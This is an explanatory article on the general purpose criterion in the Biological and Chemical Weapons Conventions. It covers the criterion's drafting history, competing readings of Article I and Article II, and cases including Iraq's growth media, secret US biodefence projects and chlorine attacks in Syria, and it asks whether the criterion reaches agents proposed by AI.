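# The general purpose criterion of the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions and agents designed by AI

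## What the two conventions ban, and why they ban by purpose

The general purpose criterion is the rule for what counts as a weapon under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Under this rule, a biological or chemical agent, whether or not it appears on a list, is a banned weapon unless it serves a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry, research or protection against attack.

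The rule exists because most dangerous chemicals and microbes also have peaceful uses. Chemical companies sell poisons by the tonne, and vaccine makers grow the bacteria they vaccinate against. A list of banned substances would also go out of date as soon as somebody made a new one. So the drafters defined the ban by purpose instead of listing substances. A tank of poisonous industrial chemical is lawful at a dye works, but in an army depot, with no permitted use to account for it, it is a chemical weapon even if nobody has yet filled a shell from it. Diplomats and lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, though the phrase appears in neither treaty.

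### The two treaties

The UN General Assembly adopted the Biological Weapons Convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to an introduction to the treaty by Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Two weeks before it entered into force, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1997) counted 162 signatures and 74 ratifications. Nearly every state now belongs to both conventions.

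A member state of the Biological Weapons Convention (the treaties say "State Party") may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins that lack a peaceful justification. Toxins are poisons of the kind living organisms make, and they fall under both conventions. A member state also may not help anyone else obtain such weapons (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021, *The vital importance of a web of prevention*). The list of banned acts omits use because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited it in war.

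The Chemical Weapons Convention has a longer list of prohibitions. According to *The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* (Perry Robinson and Meselson, 1993), member states may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, prepare militarily to use them, or help or encourage anyone to do any of this. The permitted purposes include peaceful ones such as farming and pharmaceuticals, protection against chemical weapons, military uses unrelated to chemical warfare, and law enforcement, including riot control.

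Both conventions bind states, each one separately. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the disarmament historian Jean Pascal Zanders (2025) points out that both treaties use the words "never under any circumstances", so a violation by one state does not release the others. The conventions cover companies, terrorist groups and lone chemists indirectly, through the laws that each member state must pass and enforce at home.

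The two treaties differ most in their institutions. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It consists of a conference of all member states, a 41-member executive council, and a secretariat that employs inspectors. States declare data about certain chemicals and plants, and the inspectors check the declarations on site. Any member state may also demand a "challenge" inspection of a site in another member state. The challenged state can take up to 120 hours to grant access and may cover equipment to protect secrets, but it has agreed to let the inspectors in.

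The Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspectorate. Its member states can consult one another, complain to the UN Security Council, and review the treaty at a Review Conference about every five years. Julian Perry Robinson gives an example of what consultation can achieve in *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, written around 2000 for a British parliamentary committee. In 1997 Cuba alleged that the United States had spread a crop pest on Cuban fields. Member states met under a British chairman and reached no definitive conclusion, though Cuba declared itself satisfied. According to Perry Robinson, the convention has no inspectorate because governments in the early 1970s did not agree that inspections would be worth their cost. There were later attempts to add them.

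### From a ban on use to a ban by purpose

The thinking behind the criterion is much older than either convention. In 1922 a committee of experts at the Washington Naval Conference considered what could be done about poison gas. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on Zanders's website The Trench, quotes their report. The experts thought it impossible to restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses, and impossible to prohibit research that might discover new war gases. These two observations later led diplomats to ban by purpose, but the experts instead proposed protecting cities and other large groups of noncombatants while leaving gas lawful against enemy forces. The American delegation overruled them and obtained a treaty clause against any use of gas in war, but the treaty never entered into force.

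Three years later the problem returned at a Geneva conference on the arms trade. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), also by Zanders, describes the debate. The American senator Theodore Burton proposed to ban the export of poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". This was a purpose test of a sort, and the delegates could not see how to apply it. A technical committee consulted scientists. Professor Mayer of the Collège de France answered that most of the substances were common materials, and that making them differed very little from making pharmaceuticals. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University warned that chemical factories could switch to war production "almost overnight". The committee concluded that a trade ban was unworkable in most cases, and its rapporteur added that a ban would put countries without a chemical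 industry at the mercy of those that had one. The conference instead banned the use of poisonous gases in war.

The result was the Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 and in force from 8 February 1928. States that joined it could still develop, make and store the weapons. They owed restraint only to one another, so many reserved the right to reply in kind to an attack. A ban on use hardly needs a purpose test, because there is little doubt about the purpose of a gas shell that has been fired. Banning preparations in peacetime is harder, because diplomats then have to distinguish a weapon from a drum of industrial chemical.

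Slides on chemical warfare from The Trench (2015) trace the foundations of the criterion to a report that a special commission delivered in May 1932, during the disarmament conference at Geneva. According to Zanders, the conference's draft treaty was the first text to set out the idea in full. The conference failed without adopting the draft.

A purpose-based definition entered a binding treaty in the 1950s, well before the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1954 West Germany promised its neighbours not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, as part of the agreement that let it rearm. The UK Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955) contains the official text. An annex to the third protocol defines a chemical weapon as equipment "expressly designed to use, for military purposes" the harmful properties of any chemical. The definition also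 covers chemicals that could go into such equipment, except in quantities that "do not exceed peaceful civilian requirements". The definition of biological weapons follows the same pattern. These definitions contain nearly all the elements of the later criterion: an open class of substances, an exemption for peaceful purposes, and a comparison of the amount with the need.

The Brussels definition, however, applies to the apparatus and covers the chemical only through it. Only West Germany gave up manufacture, while the other members on the European mainland accepted limits on their stocks. It is also uncertain whether the drafters knew the League of Nations texts of the 1930s. SIPRI's *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1971) traced the wording, verbatim, to a failed European defence treaty of 1952 but could not establish who wrote it.

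The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) dates serious worldwide negotiations to 1969, when Britain proposed a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. Chemical weapons were politically harder, partly because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The British text of August 1970 banned agents of types and in quantities that had "no justification for prophylactic or other peaceful purposes". The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty for both kinds of weapon, and their first draft banned "weapons" without defining the word. American delegates objected that if a weapon meant a filled shell, a state could lawfully store any amount of nerve gas in drums. They also objected that the draft gave no guidance on chemicals with both civilian and military uses. The Soviet side responded by adding delivery equipment to the ban, which left the status of the agents themselves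 as unclear as before.

In March 1971 the Soviet Union changed course and tabled a treaty on biological weapons only. This one did start from agents, and its 15 April version covered types and quantities "not designed for the prevention of disease or for other peaceful purposes". On 5 August, according to the chronology of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the two superpowers presented identical drafts, and the committee finished its work on 28 September. Hansard (1971) records a British minister, Joseph Godber, telling Parliament that the agreed text covered much the same ground as Britain's draft but stemmed directly from the Soviet one. The final definition of a weapon, however, is closer to the British wording. It depends on whether the types and quantities have a "justification", and it drops the Soviet phrase "not designed". The change matters because a stockpile can lack a justification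 even if nobody designed it for war.

The chemical treaty took another two decades. American officials were already using the criterion's present name in the 1970s, when the US State Department's *Telegram 85198 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* proposed a ban on lethal chemical weapons based on "a general purpose criterion and two toxicity standards". The lower standard would separate lethal chemicals from the rest, and the higher one would identify the most poisonous. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, talks moved slowly until the United States tabled a full draft in 1984, and they sped up after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq War. Negotiators finished in 1992. Perry Robinson writes that they had copied the purpose criterion from the Biological Weapons Convention.

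### Why the negotiators refused a closed list

Perry Robinson, who had studied chemical and biological warfare policy since the 1960s, gives two reasons for banning by purpose. Many chemicals serve war and peace equally well, so a treaty could ban only certain applications of them. Scientific advances could also make a list of banned substances out of date. He even says that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not prohibit chemical weapons, only "particular purposes to which chemicals may be put".

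Experience under the Brussels protocols supports him, because officials who turned an open definition into lists left out agents that it covered. West Germany's allies set up an agency to check that West German factories were keeping the promise of 1954. Government experts decided that the agency needed exact lists, because factory managers would not cooperate willingly with inspectors who were looking for a broad category. The chemical list, which the allies approved in 1958, had nine entries. It left out the classic choking gases of the First World War and all the tear gases, though the definition plainly covered both. An important family of nerve agents was added only in 1960. The biological list of 1959 also had nine entries, and it omitted several pathogens and toxins that the United States had brought to advanced development or production. The experts also left a heading for biological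 products with no civilian use empty. SIPRI observed that different experts might have put together entirely different lists.

Negotiators had options besides a list and a pure purpose test. In 1971 SIPRI described a compromise that would ban agents with no civilian use and limit production of the others to civilian needs, perhaps with yearly reports. Sweden had made a similar distinction in the Geneva talks. Compliance with such a scheme would have been easier to check, but every agent would still have had to be categorized beforehand, which is impossible for agents that do not yet exist. Toxicity thresholds of the American kind avoid this problem, since a laboratory can test a new chemical against them, but toxicity alone does not show whether a factory is making a chemical for pesticides or for weapons.

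The managers who wanted exact lists had a point, because an inspector can test a sample for a named chemical but has to infer a purpose from the amounts, the setting and the explanations given. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore also has lists, called schedules, which govern declarations and inspections but do not limit the ban. When Perry Robinson wrote, the schedules contained 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals. He and Meselson had estimated in 1993 that there were many millions of toxic chemicals and precursors (the chemicals used to make them). National governments have the main responsibility for everything not on the lists. Perry Robinson thought Britain was doing this work better than any other country, but he found that its annual report for 1998 did not expressly mention the criterion.

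The drafters deliberately wrote a rule that would cover agents nobody had yet discovered. But they assumed that a person or government would be behind any new agent, with a purpose that others could examine. AI systems can now propose compounds and genetic sequences that nobody asked for. Does the criterion cover such an agent when no state or person has a hostile purpose?

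## The purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention

Whether the general purpose criterion can cover an agent that nobody intended as a weapon depends first on its wording. In the Biological Weapons Convention, the criterion is in Article I, a single sentence with two numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 1 deals with agents and toxins, and paragraph 2 with the hardware for delivering them. Each paragraph has its own test, but writers on the convention often conflate the two.

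### Article I, phrase by phrase

Member states undertake never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the items in the two paragraphs. Because the ban covers retention, a stock needs a justification for as long as it is kept. A laboratory that grew a bacterium for a vaccine trial needs another peaceful reason to keep it once the trial ends.

The list of verbs does not include research. According to the University of Bradford's lecture slides *Development of the BTWC* (2024), Britain's drafts of 1969 and 1970 would also have banned research aimed at producing the weapons. The treaty scholar Nicholas Sims later suggested that member states return to that language. He conceded that it would still be unclear when research becomes prohibited work, but the researcher would then carry the burden of proof.

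Paragraph 1 covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". The convention defines none of these terms and lists no organisms. A synthesised toxin has the same legal status as one that a bacterium secretes. In English, the words about origin come straight after "toxins", which leaves room for a strained argument that they do not apply to living agents. In the equally authentic Chinese version, the words follow the whole list, as a bilingual text from UN Geneva (2023) shows. Member states have since removed the doubt by declaration.

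Article I bans these agents when the types and quantities held have no "justification" for "prophylactic", "protective" or other peaceful purposes. Tuzmukhamedov calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion, and the three elements have to be judged together. A gram of a deadly bacterium may be justified when a tonne is not, whereas a tonne of baker's yeast needs little justification. The permitted purposes are loosely worded, and the convention does not define "peaceful purposes" at all. "Prophylactic" refers to preventing disease, and Tuzmukhamedov thinks that it and "protective" may together cover vaccines, antidotes, treatments, protective clothing and filtration systems.

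Paragraph 2 of Article I covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use" the agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It is the only paragraph in the article that uses the word "hostile", and it has no exemption for peaceful purposes. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the security scholar Christian Enemark (2006) argues that the choice of "designed" over "intended" is critical because "designed" refers to how an object is engineered, not to what its user plans to do with it. Somebody might intend to stir paint with a rifle, he writes, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. On his reading, even a state-run museum could not lawfully keep a biological bomb.

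### The intention reading and the justification reading

The English text of paragraph 1 does not require a hostile purpose, but many descriptions of the convention add that requirement. On the intention reading, an agent is a weapon only if someone means it for a hostile use. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) comes close to this view. It describes the text as focused on intent, treats the purpose for which people use a technology as "the determining factor", and concludes that the convention can already deal with pathogens designed by AI. In the 1990s, some US government lawyers similarly argued that building a germ bomblet was lawful so long as nobody intended it for attack.

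The intention reading is attractive because defensive and offensive work on a pathogen can look identical in the laboratory, and the scientist's aim may be the only difference between them. A rule about aims also protects honest researchers from accusations based on the materials they store.

On the justification reading, an agent is a weapon if no peaceful purpose justifies its type and quantity, regardless of anyone's intent. Enemark reasons this way when he argues that creating novel agents with weapons potential "must presumptively contravene" Article I. He quotes Susan Wright, a historian of science, who similarly argues that there is no reasonable justification for developing a genetically engineered cowpox virus without evidence that anybody threatens to use one.

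The English wording and the negotiators' preference for the British word "justification" over the Soviet "not designed" both fit the justification reading better. The Chinese text is stricter still, because it bans types and quantities that peaceful uses do not "properly need" (a rough translation), and a stock can have some justification without being needed.

The French and Russian texts, which are also authentic, complicate this because they refer to types and quantities that are not *intended* for peaceful purposes (*destinés* in French, *prednaznacheny* in Russian). Under these versions a stock is banned if nobody intends it for peaceful purposes, and an accuser does not have to prove that somebody intends it for war. The wording therefore supports the intention reading less than it first appears to. None of the four texts makes hostile intent a condition of paragraph 1.

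Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, identifies a weakness in the justification reading as well. If the treaty bans only agents with "no justification", a state can answer any complaint by offering some justification, however minor. Raxter tries to close this gap by interpreting the treaty in light of what states have since done about laboratory safety and security. The Chinese wording would also help, because a minor justification does not establish a need. But the convention does not specify who judges whether a justification is good enough. In *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes*, Beard (2007) calls the convention "fundamentally flawed" and blames the great powers' Cold War compromises.

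Part of the disagreement is about proof rather than definition. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that assessing compliance "often involves a judgment of intent", and Enemark agrees. Someone who holds the justification reading can accept this, because a false claim of purpose justifies nothing. Some well-known definitions also fit either view. Perry Robinson (1998), in *The CWC Verification Regime*, wrote that the criterion, as copied into the chemical treaty, defines weapons by the "purposes for which they exist". Those could be the purposes the owner intends or the purposes the stock can serve.

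### What member states have agreed about artificial agents

Member states interpret Article I at their Review Conferences, in declarations they adopt by consensus. The declarations do not amend the treaty, but under the general law of treaties an interpreter takes such later agreements into account.

The first conference, in 1980, found Article I "sufficiently comprehensive to have covered recent scientific and technological developments". The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had jointly advised that engineered microbes were unlikely to offer enough advantage over natural ones to create compelling new motives for making weapons. Sweden, however, warned that somebody might construct new agents by combining existing viruses. By 1986 Britain had acknowledged that the potential was greater than it had seemed six years earlier. That year's conference declared that the convention applies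 to "all natural or artificially created" agents and toxins, and to synthetic analogues of toxins.

Ten years later, member states widened the formula, affirming in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) that the convention covers all agents and toxins, "naturally or artificially created or altered, as well as their components". A draft for the next conference, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Draft Final Declaration* (2002), used the same words, but that conference adjourned in December 2001 without adopting it. The BWC Sixth Review Conference's *Final Document* (2006) restored the wording and clarified that it applies whether an agent affects humans, animals or plants. It also applied Article I to all developments in the life sciences and "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention". The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) repeated both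 statements.

The 2022 review conference added nothing on this point. Its president announced on the last day that the whole article-by-article review had been dropped for lack of consensus, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023).

These declarations cover a pathogen with no natural counterpart, because it is an artificially created biological agent. A state therefore cannot argue that such a pathogen is exempt because the drafters of 1971 had never heard of it. The word "altered" covers a natural strain with a new trait, and "components" prevents a state from escaping the ban by storing an organism in parts. The declarations leave open whether a part that exists only as a computer file counts.

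However, each declaration since 1996 keeps the condition about types and quantities in the same sentence. A new pathogen, like an old one, therefore needs a peaceful justification, and it may have one. Enemark himself gives the example of a scientist who makes a drug-resistant bacterium to learn whether resistance could arise, so that doctors can prepare for it. His presumption against novel agents is an argument about how hard they are to justify, and member states have never adopted it.

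The purpose test also applies only to certain kinds of items. In a 2006 paper, the Netherlands described hypothetical microscopic machines, built from DNA and protein particles, that would imitate a toxin or an enzyme in the body. It warned that such devices might be too artificial for the convention to cover, and asked the conference to declare the misuse of nanotechnology a violation of Article I. The conference settled for the general phrase about other fields of science. Under that phrase, an item is not excluded because of the science that produced it, but it must still be a biological agent, a toxin, a component of one, or a means of delivering them.

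### Iraq's growth media

In the best-known case about quantity, the suspicious material was growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories culture bacteria. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out inspections. Iraq admitted only to a small defensive research programme. The inspectors found no weapons, but they traced growth media through suppliers' records.

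UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in 1995 that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988, which Iraq said were for diagnostic tests in hospitals. UNSCOM put the hospitals' needs at less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted nearly two centuries, but growth media keep for only a few years. The media had also come in large drums, whereas diagnostic laboratories buy small containers. About 17 tonnes were missing. Iraqi officials said that the size of the order was a mistake and that rioters had destroyed missing supplies at provincial hospitals in 1991.

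In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Council that Iraq had failed to account for the material, and that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of it to make agents for weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted making such agents. In August, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run the country's weapons programmes, it also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them. Iraq declared making 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax.

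The inspectors compared Iraq's purchases with its needs and inferred a banned purpose from the surplus. They did not need direct evidence of intent, and a confession confirmed their inference. The case is a limited precedent for Article I, though. UNSCOM worked under the Council's ceasefire resolution and, as Tuzmukhamedov notes, outside the convention, which Iraq had signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991. Growth medium is also neither an agent nor a toxin. The surplus was evidence of agents, to which paragraph 1 would have applied.

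The Iraqi case also does not help to choose between the readings, because both give the same result. On the intention reading, the 39 tonnes were evidence of a hidden plan, and Iraq did have one. On the justification reading, agents grown in quantities that no hospital or vaccine maker could use would have been weapons even without a plan.

Evidence from quantity is also limited in biology, because bacteria multiply and a state that holds one vial can grow a large stock later. When the amount is small, the argument has to depend on the type of agent and the reason for having it.

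### The American biodefence projects

That argument broke out in September 2001, when the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects, which its reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad also described in a book. Enemark, who tests each project against the words of Article I, cautions that the reporters' work appears to be the only public source. American officials regarded the projects as defensive because the aim was to learn what an enemy could do. The dispute is over how much the word "protective" can cover.

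Project Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, built a bomblet based on a Soviet design for scattering bacteria and tested it with harmless substitutes. Before the tests, some government lawyers argued that there was no breach without offensive intent, while colleagues answered that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". Enemark agrees with the colleagues, and the convention's text supports him. Paragraph 2 has no exception for protective work, and the bomblet's legality depends on the use engineers designed it for, so the harmless filling does not make it legal.

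James Leonard, who led the American delegation in the original negotiations, held the same view. He explained that the convention was never meant to legitimise delivery devices built for defence, since every country could then have developed the components of an entire weapon in the name of defence. *Biodefense crossing the line*, which Leonard later wrote with two other specialists, Leitenberg and Spertzel, criticises newer American plans.

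In Project Bacchus (1999–2000), officials tested whether a terrorist could assemble an anthrax plant from commercial equipment without anyone noticing. The plant worked and made about two pounds of bacteria. Paragraph 1 does not prohibit this, because the bacteria were harmless, the amount was small and the purpose was plausibly protective. Enemark suggests that the plant might still be banned equipment under paragraph 2. This is less convincing than his case against the bomblet, because paragraph 2 concerns equipment designed to *use* agents for hostile purposes, and a fermenter only makes them.

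The main test of the word "protective" is Project Jefferson, which in early 2001 aimed to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The officials in charge had the convention in mind and limited the project to a gram or less. One could argue that an anthrax strain made to defeat a vaccine is a type of agent that cannot be justified as protective in any quantity. Enemark thinks it is fairer to read the project as copying a known threat to develop defences against it, although he has some doubts about any military effort of this kind.

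Enemark does not extend this tolerance to research on imaginary threats. A defender who invents a new pathogen in order to study it has to guess what an enemy would build, and Enemark cites the arms control expert Jonathan Tucker on the danger of assuming that the enemy thinks the way the defender does. There are too many possible modifications to prepare for each one. The new organism might also leak or be stolen, and foreign governments might copy it in self-defence. But a government that waits for proof of a threat may have no countermeasure when the threat comes. Enemark grants that the ethical case for such work could be strong when the threat is specific.

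American policy on defensive research had changed over time. A White House memorandum of November 1969 allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents necessary to work out defences, without specifying which kinds. In 1989 David Huxsoll, the commander of the army's infectious disease institute, testified that the convention prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread. Yet in 2004 the deputy director of a new federal biodefence centre listed its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that this list would also describe an offensive programme.

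He also finds a double standard. In 2005 the US State Department alleged that China kept parts of an offensive programme, citing, among other concerns, studies of airborne bacteria that Chinese military scientists had published openly. Yet the United States had not mentioned any of its own three projects in the annual declarations that member states exchange to build confidence. If good intentions make defensive work lawful, other governments need some way to see those intentions, which they lack when the work is secret.

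### One organism, two quantities, two explanations

A hypothetical case shows where the readings differ. A state veterinary institute holds either one gram or fifty kilograms of the bacterium that causes anthrax, a natural disease of livestock. The director says either that the institute is testing a cattle vaccine or that the government wants a reserve to retaliate after a biological attack.

| Stock and explanation | Intention reading | Justification reading |
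|---|---|---|
| One gram, vaccine tests | Not a weapon | Not a weapon |
| Fifty kilograms, vaccine tests | Not a weapon if the director is sincere | A weapon, because the tests do not need so much |
| One gram, retaliation | A weapon | A weapon, if the justification must be one the institute really has |
| Fifty kilograms, retaliation | A weapon | A weapon |

If the director has fifty kilograms and says they are for vaccine tests, an inspector who follows the intention reading has to show that the director is lying. The amount is strong evidence of a lie, as it was in Iraq, but the director might have carelessly let the fermenters run. Carelessness is no defence on the justification reading, but a different peaceful purpose could be. Factories that produce vaccine, rather than test it, grow pathogens in bulk, so the inspector would then compare the stock with the number of doses.

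On the justification reading, the justification must be a peaceful purpose that the holder actually pursues, and the stock must fit it. If a conceivable peaceful use were enough, the gram kept for retaliation would be allowed, because a vaccine tester might hold the same amount. It must be prohibited, since retaliation is not a peaceful purpose and the duty applies "in any circumstances". Actual purposes therefore matter on this reading too, but the inspector looks for a peaceful one, and its absence is enough for a breach.

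In 2014, American government scientists found forgotten, decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. Under the intention reading, the vials were not weapons because nobody had any plans for them, but a strict justification reading would require the government to destroy them or find a peaceful use for them.

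## The purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the word "intended", which does not appear in the English text of the Biological Weapons Convention. The drafters put the word in the exception to the ban, so a poison escapes the ban only if someone intends it for a permitted purpose. A state whose laboratory has made a poison therefore cannot avoid the ban just by showing that nobody meant it as a weapon.

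### From toxic chemical to chemical weapon

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals" through its chemical action on life processes. Because the wording is "can cause", a chemical can qualify without ever having hurt anyone. The definition sets no minimum toxicity, although American officials proposed one in the 1970s, so it covers chlorine, painkillers and, at a large enough dose, table salt.

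The words "chemical action" exclude injuries that a substance causes in other ways, such as by the blast of an explosive. The definition also excludes chemicals that harm only plants. India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) notes in *Fundamental Provisions* that the preamble recognises a separate prohibition on herbicides as a method of warfare.

A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage in making a toxic chemical, and many precursors are harmless on their own. The origin of a toxic chemical and the method of producing it make no difference. Pearson (2002) writes in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, in his account of a NATO workshop, that only the product matters.

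Paragraph 1(a) exempts toxic chemicals and precursors "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as their types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes". Without this exemption, every pharmacy would hold chemical weapons. In Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018), Zanders describes prohibition as the treaty's default, meaning that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a permitted purpose covers it.

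The exception has two conditions, which the NACWC calls an "intent aspect" and an "objective element". The objective element guards against abuse of the intent aspect, since a factory manager could lie about their intentions. Both conditions must be met, so a stock that is far too large for its peaceful purpose is a weapon even if the intention is sincere, and so is a small stock if its owner means to poison someone with it.

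The rest of paragraph 1 covers hardware "specifically designed" to cause harm through the toxicity of these chemicals, and equipment for using that hardware. Chemicals and hardware count as weapons "together or separately", so nerve gas in a plain drum is now a weapon even if its owner has no shells. This settles the objection that American diplomats raised against the early Soviet draft.

### The four permitted purposes

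Paragraph 9 of Article II lists the purposes that the convention does not prohibit:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The list of permitted purposes is closed, so no other purpose qualifies. The first entry makes the list less strict, because it ends with "other peaceful purposes", which the treaty does not define. The closed list mainly constrains soldiers and police. An army may keep a poisonous rocket fuel because it uses the fuel for thrust, but it may not keep a chemical to poison enemy troops.

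In a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), the law professor Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and Justin Smith use a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas to show how the test works. Some American officials had argued that riot control agents such as tear gas were not chemical weapons, because the treaty defines them in a separate paragraph and bans them only "as a method of warfare". The three answer that tear gas causes temporary incapacitation, so it is a toxic chemical and the purpose test applies.

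They then go through the permitted purposes. Industry, farming and medicine have no use for howitzer shells. Protection might justify a few shells for training troops to operate in gas, but not a stockpile. The shells have no obvious military use except as a method of warfare, and the police have no legitimate use for artillery. The shells are therefore chemical weapons, and the state must declare and destroy them. This argument doesn't require separate evidence of the state's intent, because it treats the form in which a state holds a chemical as part of its "type", and the type and quantity rule out every permitted purpose.

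### When nobody intended anything

The English text of the Biological Weapons Convention requires a "justification" for a stock, and Raxter worried that a state could always offer some minor one. The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to evade in this respect because someone must actually intend a peaceful use, and the stock must fit that use.

Paragraph 1(a) does not specify whose intention counts, or what happens when there is none. Read literally, its exception for chemicals intended for permitted purposes does not apply without an intention, so the chemical remains a weapon by default. This reading would have absurd results. For example, a fire in a carpet warehouse gives off hydrogen cyanide, which nobody intends for any purpose, but nobody thinks that the warehouse has produced chemical weapons.

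One solution is to adopt the intention reading and require a hostile purpose, but this adds a condition that the drafters left out. The reading also fits badly with other parts of Article II. The definition of a production facility covers certain plants for chemicals that "can be used for chemical weapons purposes" and have no permitted use above one tonne a year. This part of the definition concerns capacity and need, and does not mention intention. Article II also classes shells made before 1925 as "old chemical weapons", even though nobody now plans to use them. People did once plan to use them, however, so these shells do not settle whether a poison that never had a purpose is a chemical weapon.

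A better solution is to consider the purpose of the activity rather than the purpose of each molecule. The editorial *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), in a bulletin that Meselson and Perry Robinson edited, describes the criterion this way. On this view, storing carpets is a peaceful activity, even if an accidental fire produces toxic fumes. Article II treats unwanted chemicals similarly in its rules on production facilities. A plant is not a weapons facility merely because a dangerous chemical forms there as an "unavoidable by-product" of permitted work, provided that the by-product does not exceed 3 per cent of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. This exemption applies to facilities rather than to the chemicals themselves, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that the drafters were willing to judge unintended products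 by the purpose of the work, within limits.

This reading would protect a research laboratory that makes a new poison by accident, but not indefinitely. The convention also bans retaining chemical weapons, so once the staff know what they have, they need a permitted purpose to keep it. They may study a small amount or destroy it, but it is difficult to see which permitted purpose would cover a barrel kept in a storeroom for no reason. The hardest case is the period before anyone knows what the laboratory has made, which could last longer where machines do most of the work.

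### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is used to disinfect drinking water and to make plastics and medicines. It is also one of the oldest war gases, yet it is on none of the convention's schedules. In 2021, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* described chlorine as "not an internationally banned toxin". That is true only in the sense that the convention bans purposes rather than substances. After the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, Zanders wrote that chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it deliberately to harm or kill.

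International investigators have for years treated chlorine as a chemical weapon when it is used to cause harm. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, a joint inquiry of the UN and the OPCW found that the Syrian government had repeatedly used chlorine as a weapon. After Russia vetoed that inquiry, OPCW member states decided on 27 June 2018 to have the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators. Four of the five reports by the resulting Investigation and Identification Team involve chlorine.

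| Date of report | Place and date of the chlorine attack |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 |
| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 |
| 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 |
| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 |

According to the passage quoted in Al-Bab (2020), a helicopter dropped a cylinder through the roof of a hospital at Ltamenah, and the chlorine affected at least 30 people. The Syrian government denied the attacks, and its foreign ministry dismissed the Saraqib report as "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*).

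The newest report (OPCW, 2026) describes an evening attack during a military offensive to halt the opposition's advance towards the city of Hama. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow cylinder on a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital. The cylinder burst and released chlorine, which injured 35 identified people and affected dozens more. The investigators considered 53 witness statements and had laboratories examine the cylinder's remains for traces of chlorine, including chloride in the rust inside it and changes in its paint and brass valve. They also considered whether someone had staged the scene.

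Once the chlorine is released, Article II is simple to apply, because chlorine can kill and a military attack that relies on its toxicity fits none of the permitted purposes. Before the release, an inspector could have learned little from the type and quantity, since a waterworks might keep the same cylinder. In a correction of 31 March 2026, the OPCW noted that such cylinders are "intended for multiple uses" and that the markings it had described were not meant to show origin or content. Comparing stock with need, the method that exposed Iraq's growth media, would have found nothing wrong here. The chlorine became a weapon when somebody set it aside for the attack, and an inspector could not have detected that change by examining the gas or the cylinder. The rule on hardware adds little, because industrial cylinders are not designed to poison people, though a cylinder modified for dropping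 might fall under it.

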